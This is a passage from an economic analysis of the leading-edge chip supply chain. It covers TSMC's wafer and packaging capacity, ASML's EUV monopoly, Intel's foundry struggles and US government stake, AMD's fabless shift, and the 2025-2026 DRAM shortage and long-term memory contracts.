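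The three companies have very unequal shares of the market. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below. It uses a range because the usual estimate of 90 percent may include 7-nanometer capacity. At 90 percent, TSMC's share alone would bring the market's concentration index to 8,100. Across all foundry revenue, including older processes, TrendForce put TSMC's share at 71 percent in the third quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at about 7 percent.

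Samsung and Intel can both use revenue from other products to pay for their leading-edge factories. Companies that only run foundries don't have this option, and TSMC is the only one of them still at the leading edge.

TSMC's profits are consistent with the full factory in the table. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion, a gross margin of 66.4 percent and an operating margin of 58.7 percent. The gross margin was 1.3 points lower than in the previous quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the drop to the 2-nanometer process, which is still new and expensive to run.

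### How much capacity AI chips use

AI accelerators use a modest share of the world's leading-edge wafers but a large share of TSMC's advanced packaging. Epoch AI calculated wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up the result to include other manufacturers. Its quarterly figures for the 5- and 3-nanometer generations add up to about 3.8 million wafers in 2025. When Epoch AI checked its count of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers against one from the research firm SemiAnalysis, its own was 4 to 13 percent higher, depending on the quarter.

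Nvidia's Blackwell chips would take up a much larger share of packaging capacity than of wafer supply. At two dies per chip and about 38 good dies per wafer, the 4.5 to 5 million units in Epoch AI's cost model would need around 250,000 wafers, or between 6 and 7 percent of the 2025 supply. If about 15 B200s fit on a packaging wafer, a reasonable guess given their size, the same chips would need some 320,000 packaging wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC could process about 645,000 in 2025, so these chips would take about half, even if no packages failed.

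Phones, computers and servers use most of the other leading-edge wafers. TSMC reports that 68 percent of its revenue comes from "high-performance computing", but that category includes ordinary server processors and networking chips. Its management said in January 2026 that accelerators alone brought in a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that it rose from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025, and that it will reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of this year. The number of accelerators will grow more slowly because packages are getting bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer, although each one does more computing. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions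 nine and fourteen times that area.

Wafers have become scarce too. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it is building three more factories for 3-nanometer chips and has just decided on a fourth. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Customers kept raising their forecasts, so Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

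### Who gets the packaging

TSMC divides up its capacity in private negotiations, often years ahead. It asks customers for their plans, talks to the cloud companies that buy from those customers, and sends staff to American data centers to check on construction and electricity supply. These checks make sense before spending $20 billion on a factory, because customers have an incentive to order more than they need during a shortage.

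Most estimates of how CoWoS capacity is divided among customers come from banks and research firms. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to take about 60 percent of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom about 15 percent and AMD about 11 percent. Many of Broadcom's wafers are for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps design. Epoch AI counts TPU wafers under Google and Trainium wafers under Amazon, whichever company places the order, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Morgan Stanley's.

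The division of packaging capacity affects competition among chip designers, because a designer can't win customers it can't supply. If AMD released a much better accelerator than Nvidia's, its 11 percent of the packaging would let it take only a small part of Nvidia's sales until TSMC gave it more, and Nvidia might already have reserved most of the new capacity. Nvidia could do this without any favoritism from TSMC, just by ordering earlier and in larger amounts.

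### How ASML became the only supplier of EUV machines

Older lithography machines print with ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 193 nanometers. EUV light's wavelength is 13.5 nanometers, so it can print much finer patterns, but it is hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a powerful laser hits about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma that emits EUV. The mirrors have to be almost perfectly smooth, and even then each one absorbs about a third of the light.

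Researchers in Japan and the United States began experimenting with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s. In 1997, Intel and several other chip companies formed a consortium that paid American national laboratories about $250 million to develop it. ASML, then smaller than the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, got permission from the US government to take part in 1999. Nikon and Canon, which did not, worked on EUV in Japan, but neither ever sold a production machine. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers only began using EUV in volume in 2018 and 2019. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years.

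In 2012, EUV light sources were still far too weak for mass production, and ASML asked its largest customers to share the cost of development. Intel, TSMC and Samsung, the three companies that still make leading-edge processors today, agreed to pay €1.38 billion toward research on EUV and on larger wafers. They also bought 23 percent of ASML's shares for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed that money on to its existing shareholders, so it did not fund research. If ASML had given up on EUV, the three customers would have had to print their finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slow and expensive.

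ASML itself depends on sole suppliers. Carl Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that hits the tin. Both developed their parts with ASML over many years, and no other company makes them to the same standard. ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source, in 2013, and in 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. A new competitor would need equivalents of all these parts as well as its own machine.

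ASML shipped 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, one more than in the second, TMTPost reports. Processor manufacturers accounted for 54 percent of its machine sales and memory makers for the rest. Total sales were €11.7 billion and the gross margin was 57.5 percent. A year earlier, ASML (2025) had reported sales of €7.5 billion and a gross margin of 51.6 percent.

ASML still can't make enough machines. It planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Together, the two increases would raise capacity by 69 percent. ASML now says its planned capacity will fall short of demand in both years and is looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). Some customers are already asking about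 orders for 2029 and 2030.

### Could anyone else enter?

China is making the most serious attempt to build a rival EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for producing them was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

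ASML took about twelve years to get from its first EUV prototypes to volume production. At the same pace, China would get there in the late 2030s. It should be faster, since it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it before. Because American pressure has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, the government may also be willing to pay for one that no private company could operate at a profit.

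American efforts are smaller and further from production. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $100 million for a lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and planned to run its own chip factories. Another start-up, xLight, is developing a more powerful source of EUV light. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight. If the light source works, xLight hopes to connect it to ASML's machines, so it would supply ASML rather than compete with it.

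ASML will sell machines to anyone outside China who can pay, which makes it easier to start a new leading-edge foundry. But those machines will be scarce until at least 2028, and TSMC says it arranges its equipment with suppliers well in advance. Terafab, a chip factory project from Tesla and SpaceX, is a good test of whether a newcomer can enter, because its backers have plenty of money and need a lot of chips themselves. Wei said in October that TSMC and Terafab were discussing whether TSMC could use some of the project's capacity. He said several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to operate the factory. A deal on those terms would add buildings and money to the industry but not another manufacturer.

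New suppliers could enter these markets, but probably not in time to relieve the current shortage. A Chinese EUV machine in the early 2030s seems plausible. For buyers outside China, the more realistic alternatives to TSMC are Samsung and Intel, which already have EUV machines.

### Why TSMC and ASML don't charge more

TSMC and ASML have more orders than they can fill, which suggests that their prices are too low to balance supply and demand. A company maximizing this year's profit would raise prices until demand matched what it could supply.

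TSMC's and ASML's customers could afford to pay more. The processor dies in a B200 cost about $900 and the packaging about $1,100, and Nvidia sells the finished chip for around $32,000. If TSMC doubled both prices and Nvidia absorbed the whole increase, Nvidia would still keep about three quarters of the sale price as gross profit. EUV machines are also a small part of the cost of a wafer. If a machine costs €220 million, lasts five years and prints 1.4 million layers a year, it adds about €31 per layer, or about €630 for a wafer with 20 EUV layers. TSMC sells such a wafer for roughly $20,000.

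Memory makers have shown much less restraint on pricing than TSMC. CXMT's gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5 percent, higher than Micron's. DRAM is a fairly standard product whose price moves quickly with the market. TSMC negotiates with each customer long before production, so its prices respond slowly to a boom, and its apparent restraint may partly reflect that delay.

ASML sells to a few very large customers that can postpone a purchase. Its newest machine, High-NA EUV, prints finer patterns in a single pass and costs around €350 million. TSMC doesn't plan to use it until 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Until then, TSMC can use its existing EUV machines, printing a layer in more than one pass if necessary. Because TSMC can wait, ASML is limited in what it can charge for the new machine, even though no other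 company makes one.

TSMC also has to consider that customers could turn to another foundry if it charged much more. Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung's foundry. A few more contracts of that size would help Samsung fill its factories, and the table earlier in this section shows how much that would affect its costs. A very profitable customer such as Nvidia could also afford to help fund a second foundry through its difficult early years, much as ASML's customers helped fund EUV development in 2012.

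The restraint has limits. TSMC's gross margin has risen twenty percentage points from 46 percent in 2019, and ASML's rose six points in the past year. TSMC's increase is partly due to fuller factories, but it has also raised its prices. For now, it seems to care more about keeping competitors out than about charging as much as it can. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

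## Intel: what became of the integrated manufacturer

For about two decades, Intel's combination of chip design and manufacturing worked better than anything its competitors had. Its circuit designers worked alongside the engineers developing the next manufacturing process, so if a circuit ran too slowly, Intel could change either the layout or the transistor. In 2012 it began selling processors with FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the silicon like a fin and leak less current. TSMC took about three more years to produce them in volume.

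PC sales paid for this. In 2011, near the peak, manufacturers shipped more than 350 million PCs, and about four in five had an Intel processor. Those sales kept Intel's factories full and its cost per wafer low, and Intel earned both the designer's profit and the manufacturer's. The risk was that Intel's factories had no large customer except its own designers, who had no other supplier.

### How Intel lost its lead

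Before the iPhone launched in 2007, Apple asked Intel to make its processor. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, turned the business down because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost. Otellini told The Atlantic in 2013 that the forecast had been wrong, and that Apple sold a hundred times as many phones as anyone had expected. Intel later tried to sell phone chips, lost more than $7 billion on mobile products in 2013 and 2014, and gave up on phones in 2016. TSMC made many of the processors for the billion or more phones sold each year, which gave it the kind of volume that PCs had given Intel.

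The worst setback was in manufacturing. Intel planned to start making 10-nanometer chips around 2016 but didn't produce them in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without EUV machines. Some layers took four or more passes to print, and too many chips came out defective. Integration made the delay more damaging, because Intel had designed its next processor core for that process alone and couldn't sell it until the factories were ready. In 2020 its desktop chips still used a core from 2015. Intel reworked a newer core for its old 14-nanometer process in 2021, but the core was so large that the chip had only eight of them, two fewer than the chip it replaced.

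Intel also failed repeatedly in accelerators. It canceled a graphics processor called Larrabee in 2009. It bought the AI chip start-up Nervana in 2016, then dropped Nervana's chips after paying $2 billion for another start-up, Habana, in 2019. In 2024 Intel missed its modest target of $500 million in sales of Habana's Gaudi accelerators. TSMC made the Gaudi chips, so Intel's own factories weren't to blame for the shortfall.

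By 2024 TSMC was also making the main processor dies for Intel's newest laptop and desktop chips. Intel was paying TSMC's profit margin while its own factories lost more than $13 billion that year. Intel has since brought much of this work back in-house with 18A, its current leading-edge process. It makes some of its new laptop processors with ASML's High-NA EUV machines (Intel, 2026), years before TSMC plans to use them.

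Gartner found that Intel's share of chip industry revenue fell from 12 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in 2025. Even if Intel had kept its 2021 revenue of roughly $72.5 billion, its share would have fallen to 9 percent because Nvidia and the memory makers grew. Intel's revenue also fell by about a third, partly because it sold its flash memory business to SK Hynix.

### AMD without its factories

AMD sells processors that run the same software as Intel's, and it used to make them itself. In 2009 it was short of money and moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries. An investment fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government provided most of the cash, and GlobalFoundries took on about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt.

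| | Intel revenue, $ billion | AMD revenue, $ billion | Intel as a multiple of AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 35.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 55.4 | 4.0 | 14 |
| 2021 | 79.0 | 16.4 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 52.9 | 34.6 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.5 | 13.4 | 1.2 |

AMD did worse in its first six years without factories than it had with them. It released a poor processor design in 2011, and its contract with GlobalFoundries obliged it to keep buying wafers. In 2012 it agreed to pay $320 million to get out of some of those purchases. AMD's recovery began in 2017 with a new design called Zen, which GlobalFoundries made on a process licensed from Samsung. When GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometer process the next year, AMD gave the work to TSMC. In 2019 AMD was selling 7-nanometer server processors while Intel's were still at 14 nanometers.

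AMD forecast higher revenue than Intel for the last quarter of 2026, TMTPost reports. AMD's data center revenue was already higher in the third quarter, at $8.5 billion to Intel's $7.3 billion, but that figure includes accelerators, so Intel probably still sells more server processors. AMD's total revenue also includes Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips that it bought in 2022.

AMD's move to TSMC is the best evidence for the fabless model. A year after its previous manufacturer stopped competing to make the most advanced chips, AMD was selling chips made by a better one. Intel's factories fell behind at about the same time, but Intel did not release PC processors with main dies made by TSMC until 2024.

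Still, the comparison can't show that giving up its factories made AMD successful. AMD shrank as a fabless company until it had a good design, and Intel's Gaudi chips failed even though TSMC made them. AMD was also lucky that TSMC pulled ahead just as AMD became free to use it. A comparison of only two companies can't separate these causes.

The memory makers are also evidence against any general rule that integration fails. All three are integrated, and Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $73 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Memory may suit integration better because a DRAM chip is mostly one small circuit repeated billions of times, so designing the chip and developing the manufacturing process are nearly the same job. Integration seems to work badly when a company's own products no longer fill a leading-edge factory, as happened to both AMD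 and Intel.

### Why other companies didn't want Intel to make their chips

Intel could fill its factories by making other companies' chips. It first tried this in the early 2010s, when it had the best manufacturing process. Its most important customer, the programmable-chip maker Altera, had to wait for Intel's delayed 14-nanometer process, and Intel bought Altera in 2015. Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, tried again on a much larger scale, planning factories in several countries and promising five process generations in four years.

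Many potential customers competed with Intel and didn't want to show it their designs. Intel had also built its design tools for its own engineers, so outsiders had to wait for versions that worked with standard software. Intel's schedule was also hard to trust. In September 2024 it dropped 20A, one of the five processes it had promised, shortly before the first products were due. A year later, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said Intel wasn't an option yet, though he would like it to be.

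Lip-Bu Tan, who took over as chief executive in March 2025, was more careful with money. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might stop developing 14A, the process after 18A, unless it found a major customer. Stopping would save Intel from building another empty factory, but the warning made customers harder to find, because few companies would spend years designing a chip for a process that might never exist. In July 2026 Intel committed to volume production of 14A in 2028, according to *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026).

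Customers also have reason to fear that Intel would put its own products first in a shortage. In October 2026 Tan said that Intel couldn't make enough server processors and that increasing their supply was his immediate priority. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, lists the causes Tan gave: yields and production times on the Intel 3 process needed to improve, packaging materials were scarce, and an explosion had killed two workers and shut down a factory in Israel. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, points out that Intel had also canceled factories in three countries before it ran out of capacity. Outside customers would mostly use newer processes than Intel 3, but they would still compete with Intel's own chips for packaging materials and investment.

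### Who has committed to Intel

On November 18, 2026, Tan announced that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. The customer will use an improved version called 18A-P, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026). Intel has not disclosed the customer's name or the size of the order. It's unclear why Tan called this customer the first, since Microsoft and Amazon each announced plans for an 18A chip in 2024, and the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August 2026 that it would develop chips on 18A-P. Perhaps the new customer is the first to commit to large-scale production.

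Microsoft will also use EMIB, Intel's advanced packaging technology, for chips it designs for its Azure cloud, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). The companies haven't said which chip will use it or when. Packaging may be the easiest business for Intel to win, because TSMC's packaging capacity is scarce and customers can still have their processor dies made elsewhere.

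Terafab, the Tesla and SpaceX project, is paying to license Intel's 14A process. Intel was more flexible about the terms than TSMC, according to *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026). Terafab aims to start trial production in mid-2027, but ASML has postponed delivery of an EUV machine from December to early next year because the building isn't ready. Tesla has therefore talked to Intel about making its AI chips in Intel's own factories.

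Other companies are only considering Intel as a manufacturer. Eight large chip buyers are evaluating 14A, according to the investment bank Piper Sandler, as reported in TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). Apple will also reportedly use 18A-P for future Macs, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed this.

Intel's foundry still earns very little from outside customers. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports foundry revenue of $6.7 billion and sales between Intel's own divisions of $6.3 billion. If nearly all of those internal sales were the foundry's, outside customers paid it roughly $400 million. TSMC's revenue in the same quarter was more than a hundred times that. Some of the $400 million probably came from Altera, which Intel owned outright until September 2025.

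The foundry division's losses are shrinking. It lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 percent of its revenue, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). A year earlier it had lost $2.3 billion, about 55 percent of its revenue. Tan says the yield on 18A has reached 70 percent, but does not say how he measures it. The size of the foundry's loss depends partly on the prices Intel sets for the wafers its product divisions buy. The whole company's operating margin does not depend on those prices. It rose from 5 to 15.3 percent over the year, but is still only about a quarter of TSMC's.

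### Samsung and Rapidus

Samsung's foundry has the same conflict of interest as Intel's, because Samsung also sells phones and designs processors. In 2022 it was the first company to start producing 3-nanometer chips, but its yields were poor, and both Qualcomm and Nvidia moved important products to TSMC that year. Samsung's non-memory revenue fell another 8 percent in 2025, according to Gartner. The Tesla contract is a sign of improvement, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) links to a report that the AI company Anthropic is turning to a 2-nanometer Samsung chip.

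Samsung can also afford to wait for customers. Its chip division's operating profit from a single quarter would pay for three leading-edge factories at $20 billion each, and Intel has no comparable source of money.

Rapidus sells no chips of its own, so it has no conflict of interest, but it also has no products to fill a factory while it looks for customers. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion. By 2025 the Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, more than 200 times as much. Rapidus licensed 2-nanometer technology from IBM and made its first working test transistors in July 2025. It still has to show that it can make chips in volume at an acceptable yield.

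### The US government's shares in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. It had already promised Intel the money, as $5.7 billion in unpaid factory grants and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. Under the agreement, the government also gave up its right to reclaim grants it had already paid. It has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters.

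The government also received the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. That makes it expensive for Intel to spin off its factories, as AMD did in 2009. If Intel did so when its shares were trading at $100, the government could buy about 240 million of them for $80 less than the market price, gaining around $19 billion at other shareholders' expense.

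In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy about 4 percent of Intel for $5 billion, at $23.28 a share. Under a separate part of the deal, Intel will design both processors for Nvidia's data center systems and PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. Nvidia did not promise to have Intel manufacture its GPUs.

The government's investment in Intel has gained a great deal of value. Intel put the shares for the military program in escrow and hands them over as it does the work. When the share price rises, Intel records a loss on the shares it still owes, and that loss was $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The escrow originally held about 159 million shares, so the price must have risen by at least $86. This accounting loss is the main reason for the $11.4 billion nine-month net loss reported in Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). The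 gain isn't secure, since Intel's shares fell by as much as 30 percent on October 30, the day after it published a weak forecast.

### Should public money keep a second supplier alive?

The main argument for public support of Intel is that chip buyers have a coordination problem. They would all benefit from an alternative that limited TSMC's prices and protected them if TSMC's factories stopped, but each would prefer to keep buying from TSMC and let the others support Intel. If a second supplier were worth $1 billion a year to each of eight buyers and cost $6 billion a year to keep going, the buyers would together gain $2 billion a year, but none would pay the $6 billion alone. A government could pay it. Waiting is also risky, because a manufacturer that stops developing new processes loses engineers and experience that it may never recover.

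Critics object that the government now owns part of Intel while making decisions about tariffs, mergers and exports that affect Intel's competitors. Customers may feel pressure to order from Intel to stay on good terms with the White House, even if TSMC's chips are better. Managers who expect a government rescue have less reason to control costs.

So far there is little sign that Intel has become careless with money. It cut its workforce from 101,400 to 82,300 in the year to June 2026, with the sale of Altera accounting for about 3,000 of the departures. Its capital spending fell to $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026, from $10.7 billion a year earlier. But the drop in capital spending is awkward for supporters of the deal, who wanted more American chip manufacturing. Intel was spending about a quarter as much as TSMC, then ran short of capacity, and now plans to increase spending significantly.

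It is harder to tell whether customers feel pressure, because a company that used Intel for political reasons would be unlikely to admit it. Nvidia invested four weeks after the government did. But TSMC can't meet demand, so customers also have commercial reasons to help Intel. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said on December 1 that some foundry customers were considering buying shares, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments*. ASML's customers bought shares in ASML in 2012, with no government stake involved.

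The conflict of interest could get worse if the government also takes a stake in Nvidia. White House officials have urged President Trump to consider one, EconoTimes reports. The government would then own part of both Intel and one of Intel's largest potential customers, while also deciding where Nvidia may sell its chips.

It is uncertain how much the government's stake helped Intel recover. The $8.9 billion would cover about a year of the foundry's losses at this year's rate. In August 2026 Intel raised more than twice that from ordinary investors. Martin reports $20 billion and Blackwood $23 billion, probably because the banks used their customary option to sell 15 percent more shares. Investors might have been less willing a year earlier, so the government's support may have mattered then. But Intel's data center revenue grew 78 percent in the year to the third quarter because AI agents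 need many ordinary processors as well as accelerators. That demand would have helped Intel whoever owned its shares, and it has done much more to fill Intel's factories than outside customers have.

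## The memory makers and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are integrated manufacturers like Intel, but the memory shortage has made them more profitable than ever. In the third quarter of 2026 they earned 87 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, which TrendForce put at $192.6 billion. The table uses TrendForce's estimates, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

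| | DRAM revenue, $ billion | Share, percent | Growth in one quarter, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 72.8 | 37.8 | 19.4 |
| SK Hynix | 55.3 | 28.7 | 43.4 |
| Micron | 39.8 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Nanya | 4.2 | 2.2 | 59.9 |
| Winbond | 1.5 | 0.8 | 48.9 |

These shares give a concentration index of at least 2,680, well above the merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800. The table doesn't include the Chinese company CXMT, whose revenue of about $17 billion would be almost 9 percent of the market and would raise the index to around 2,760. High-bandwidth memory is even more concentrated, because the big three have practically all of the sales.

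### How twenty makers became three

In the mid-1990s about twenty companies made DRAM. An industry body sets the standards for how the chips connect and communicate, so a computer maker can replace one company's chips with another's and mostly chooses on price. During booms, many companies ordered new factories, which took two years or more to build and opened at about the same time. Prices then collapsed, but the companies kept their machines running because they had already paid for them, so prices often stayed low until a company ran out of money.

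DRAM prices fell by roughly three quarters in 1996, and the Asian financial crisis followed a year later. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. Hyundai took over LG's chip business in 1999, at the Korean government's urging, and the combined company became Hynix. In Japan, NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM operations into Elpida, which later absorbed Mitsubishi's. Toshiba left the ordinary DRAM business after prices collapsed again in 2001.

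The next glut began in 2007. Qimonda, a spin-off of the German chipmaker Infineon, filed for insolvency in January 2009. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 with debts of about ¥448 billion, and Micron bought it the following year.

Efficiency alone doesn't explain which companies survived. Hynix came close to failing in 2001, and its creditors, some of them state-owned banks, rescued it by turning debt into shares. The United States and the European Union considered this a subsidy and put tariffs on its chips. In 2002 Hynix's board rejected a plan to sell its memory business to Micron. If the sale had gone through, there might be only two large DRAM makers today. Hynix, which the SK group bought control of in 2012, now leads the market in HBM.

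Standardization also helps explain why the memory industry never split into fabless companies and foundries. A fabless processor company can sell a better design at a higher price, but a standard DRAM chip leaves little room for that. Most of the cost savings come from making each memory cell smaller, which is the manufacturer's work. DRAM cells also contain capacitors that processors don't need, so a processor foundry can't easily switch to making DRAM. A few small foundries, including Taiwan's PSMC, do make DRAM for other companies. HBM is moving slightly toward the foundry model, because SK Hynix has TSMC make the logic die at the bottom of its newest stacks.

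### From AI accelerators to laptops

The shortage stems from the slump of 2022 and 2023. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts in late 2022, and Samsung followed in April 2023. Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won that year. Memory makers put off new factories because of such losses, so they had little spare capacity when AI companies began ordering large amounts of HBM.

HBM also takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that it needed about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of DDR5, the standard DRAM in new PCs and servers. If a factory that processes 100,000 wafers of DDR5 a month moves 20,000 of them to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 20 percent. Its total output in gigabytes falls by about 13 percent, because each HBM wafer yields about a third as many gigabytes as the DDR5 wafer it replaces.

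The switch made commercial sense in 2025. In the quarter that ended that May, Micron's cloud memory unit, which sells its HBM, had a gross margin of 58 percent, compared with 24 percent for the unit that sells memory for phones and PCs.

Ordinary DRAM then became scarce. Between April and June 2025 all three makers announced plans to wind down DDR4, an older type that many devices still used. By October, SK Hynix had found buyers for all the DRAM and flash memory it would make in 2026, as Financial News' *'Record 11.4 Trillion' SK hynix to Begin Supplying HBM4 from Q4 (Comprehensive)* (2025) reported. In December, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand.

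Cloud companies made the shortage worse by also buying ordinary DRAM for the conventional processors in their AI servers. TrendForce says their extra orders for server memory were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. PC and phone makers were competing for output from the same factories.

Micron's accounts suggest that most of its revenue growth came from higher prices. Its revenue was $41.5 billion in the quarter that ended in May 2026, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, while its cost of goods sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion (Micron, 2026). If a gigabyte of memory cost the same to make in both years, Micron sold about 10 percent more memory at about four times the price. That cost usually falls over time, so the price increase was probably somewhat smaller and the growth in volume somewhat larger.

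Micron's gross margin rose from 37.7 to 84.6 percent that year. SK Hynix's operating margin rose from 47 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (DIGITIMES, *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*) to 80 percent a year later. Samsung's chip division, which includes its foundry, had an operating margin of about 72 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies that buy memory are doing much worse. Samsung's own device division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, lost 0.8 trillion won (about $550 million) in the same quarter, TMTPost reports. Worldwide PC shipments fell about 20 percent from a year earlier, and Intel expects them to fall around another 10 percent in 2027.

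### How a memory price reaches a product's cost

The cost-share rule that Akimitsu uses can be written as a formula:

percentage rise in cost ≈ input's share of the cost × percentage rise in its price

It holds exactly, even for large increases, if the manufacturer keeps using the same amount of the input and the share is measured before the increase.

In November 2025, TrendForce estimated that memory made up 10 to 15 percent of the cost of a smartphone's parts. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up about 45 percent of the cost of producing Nvidia's B200 accelerator. The table shows what happens to both products' costs when the price of memory quadruples. The phone's $400 parts cost is hypothetical, but the percentages don't depend on it.

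| | Smartphone | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of parts before | $400 | $6,400 |
| Memory's share before | 12% | 45% |
| Cost of memory, before and after | $48, $192 | $2,900, $11,600 |
| Rise in total cost | 36% | 136% |
| Memory's share after | 35% | 77% |

The accelerator's cost rises far more, but Nvidia could afford the increase more easily, because it would still keep more than half of a $32,000 selling price as gross profit. A company that sold the phone for $550 would have had $150 left after paying for parts, and would now have $6. It would have to raise the price, put less memory in the phone or stop selling it. HBM prices may not rise as fast as ordinary DRAM prices, so the accelerator column is a stress test, not an estimate of what Nvidia now pays.

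The last row shows why later increases in memory prices add more to the cost of a phone. Before the shortage, a 10 percent rise in memory prices would have added 1.2 percent to that cost. After the fourfold increase, another 10 percent rise adds 3.5 percent. TrendForce says PC and phone makers are now close to the highest memory costs they can absorb.

Higher memory prices also affect cloud companies. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated in June that memory took about 35 percent of spending on AI infrastructure and called it a "memory tax". At that share, a further 20 percent rise in memory prices would add 7 percent to the cost of the same equipment.

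### Long-term contracts and the buyers without them

Large customers have responded by signing long-term contracts. By June 2026 Micron had 16 of them, covering 2026 to 2030, with four of the largest cloud companies, nine smaller automotive suppliers and some medium-sized technology companies. The customers must pay for the agreed volumes even if they no longer want them. They have put up $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit as security.

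Each contract has a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum is roughly the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The minimum would give Micron a higher gross margin than it had in the best quarter of any earlier boom, when its margin peaked in the low 60s. Even so, prices could fall by nearly 60 percent before the minimum protected Micron. At a gross margin of 84.6 percent, memory that sells for $100 costs Micron $15.40 to make. If that cost doesn't change, selling the same memory for about $41 still gives a margin of 62 percent.

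SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with about ten customers, TMTPost reports. Samsung has signed ten, is negotiating ten more, and wants such agreements to cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity. According to TrendForce, price ceilings already apply to nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy.

Most of the remaining price increases have to come from the other half. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026. If prices in the capped half were already at their ceiling, prices in the uncapped half would have to rise by 20 to 30 percent to produce that average.

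Size and cash largely determine who gets a contract. A small PC maker can't easily put down a deposit for five years of memory, and people who buy memory for their own computers have no access to these contracts. But buyers without a contract can switch suppliers if prices collapse. Customers with contracts will have less reason to try a new supplier before 2031, since they must pay Micron anyway. That could make it harder for new memory makers to grow once the shortage ends.

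### CXMT and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028

CXMT is the first new DRAM maker in decades to become large. It began in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016 with local government money, and later acquired technical documents and patent licenses that had belonged to Qimonda. It listed its shares in July 2026 and is now one of the world's ten most valuable chip companies.

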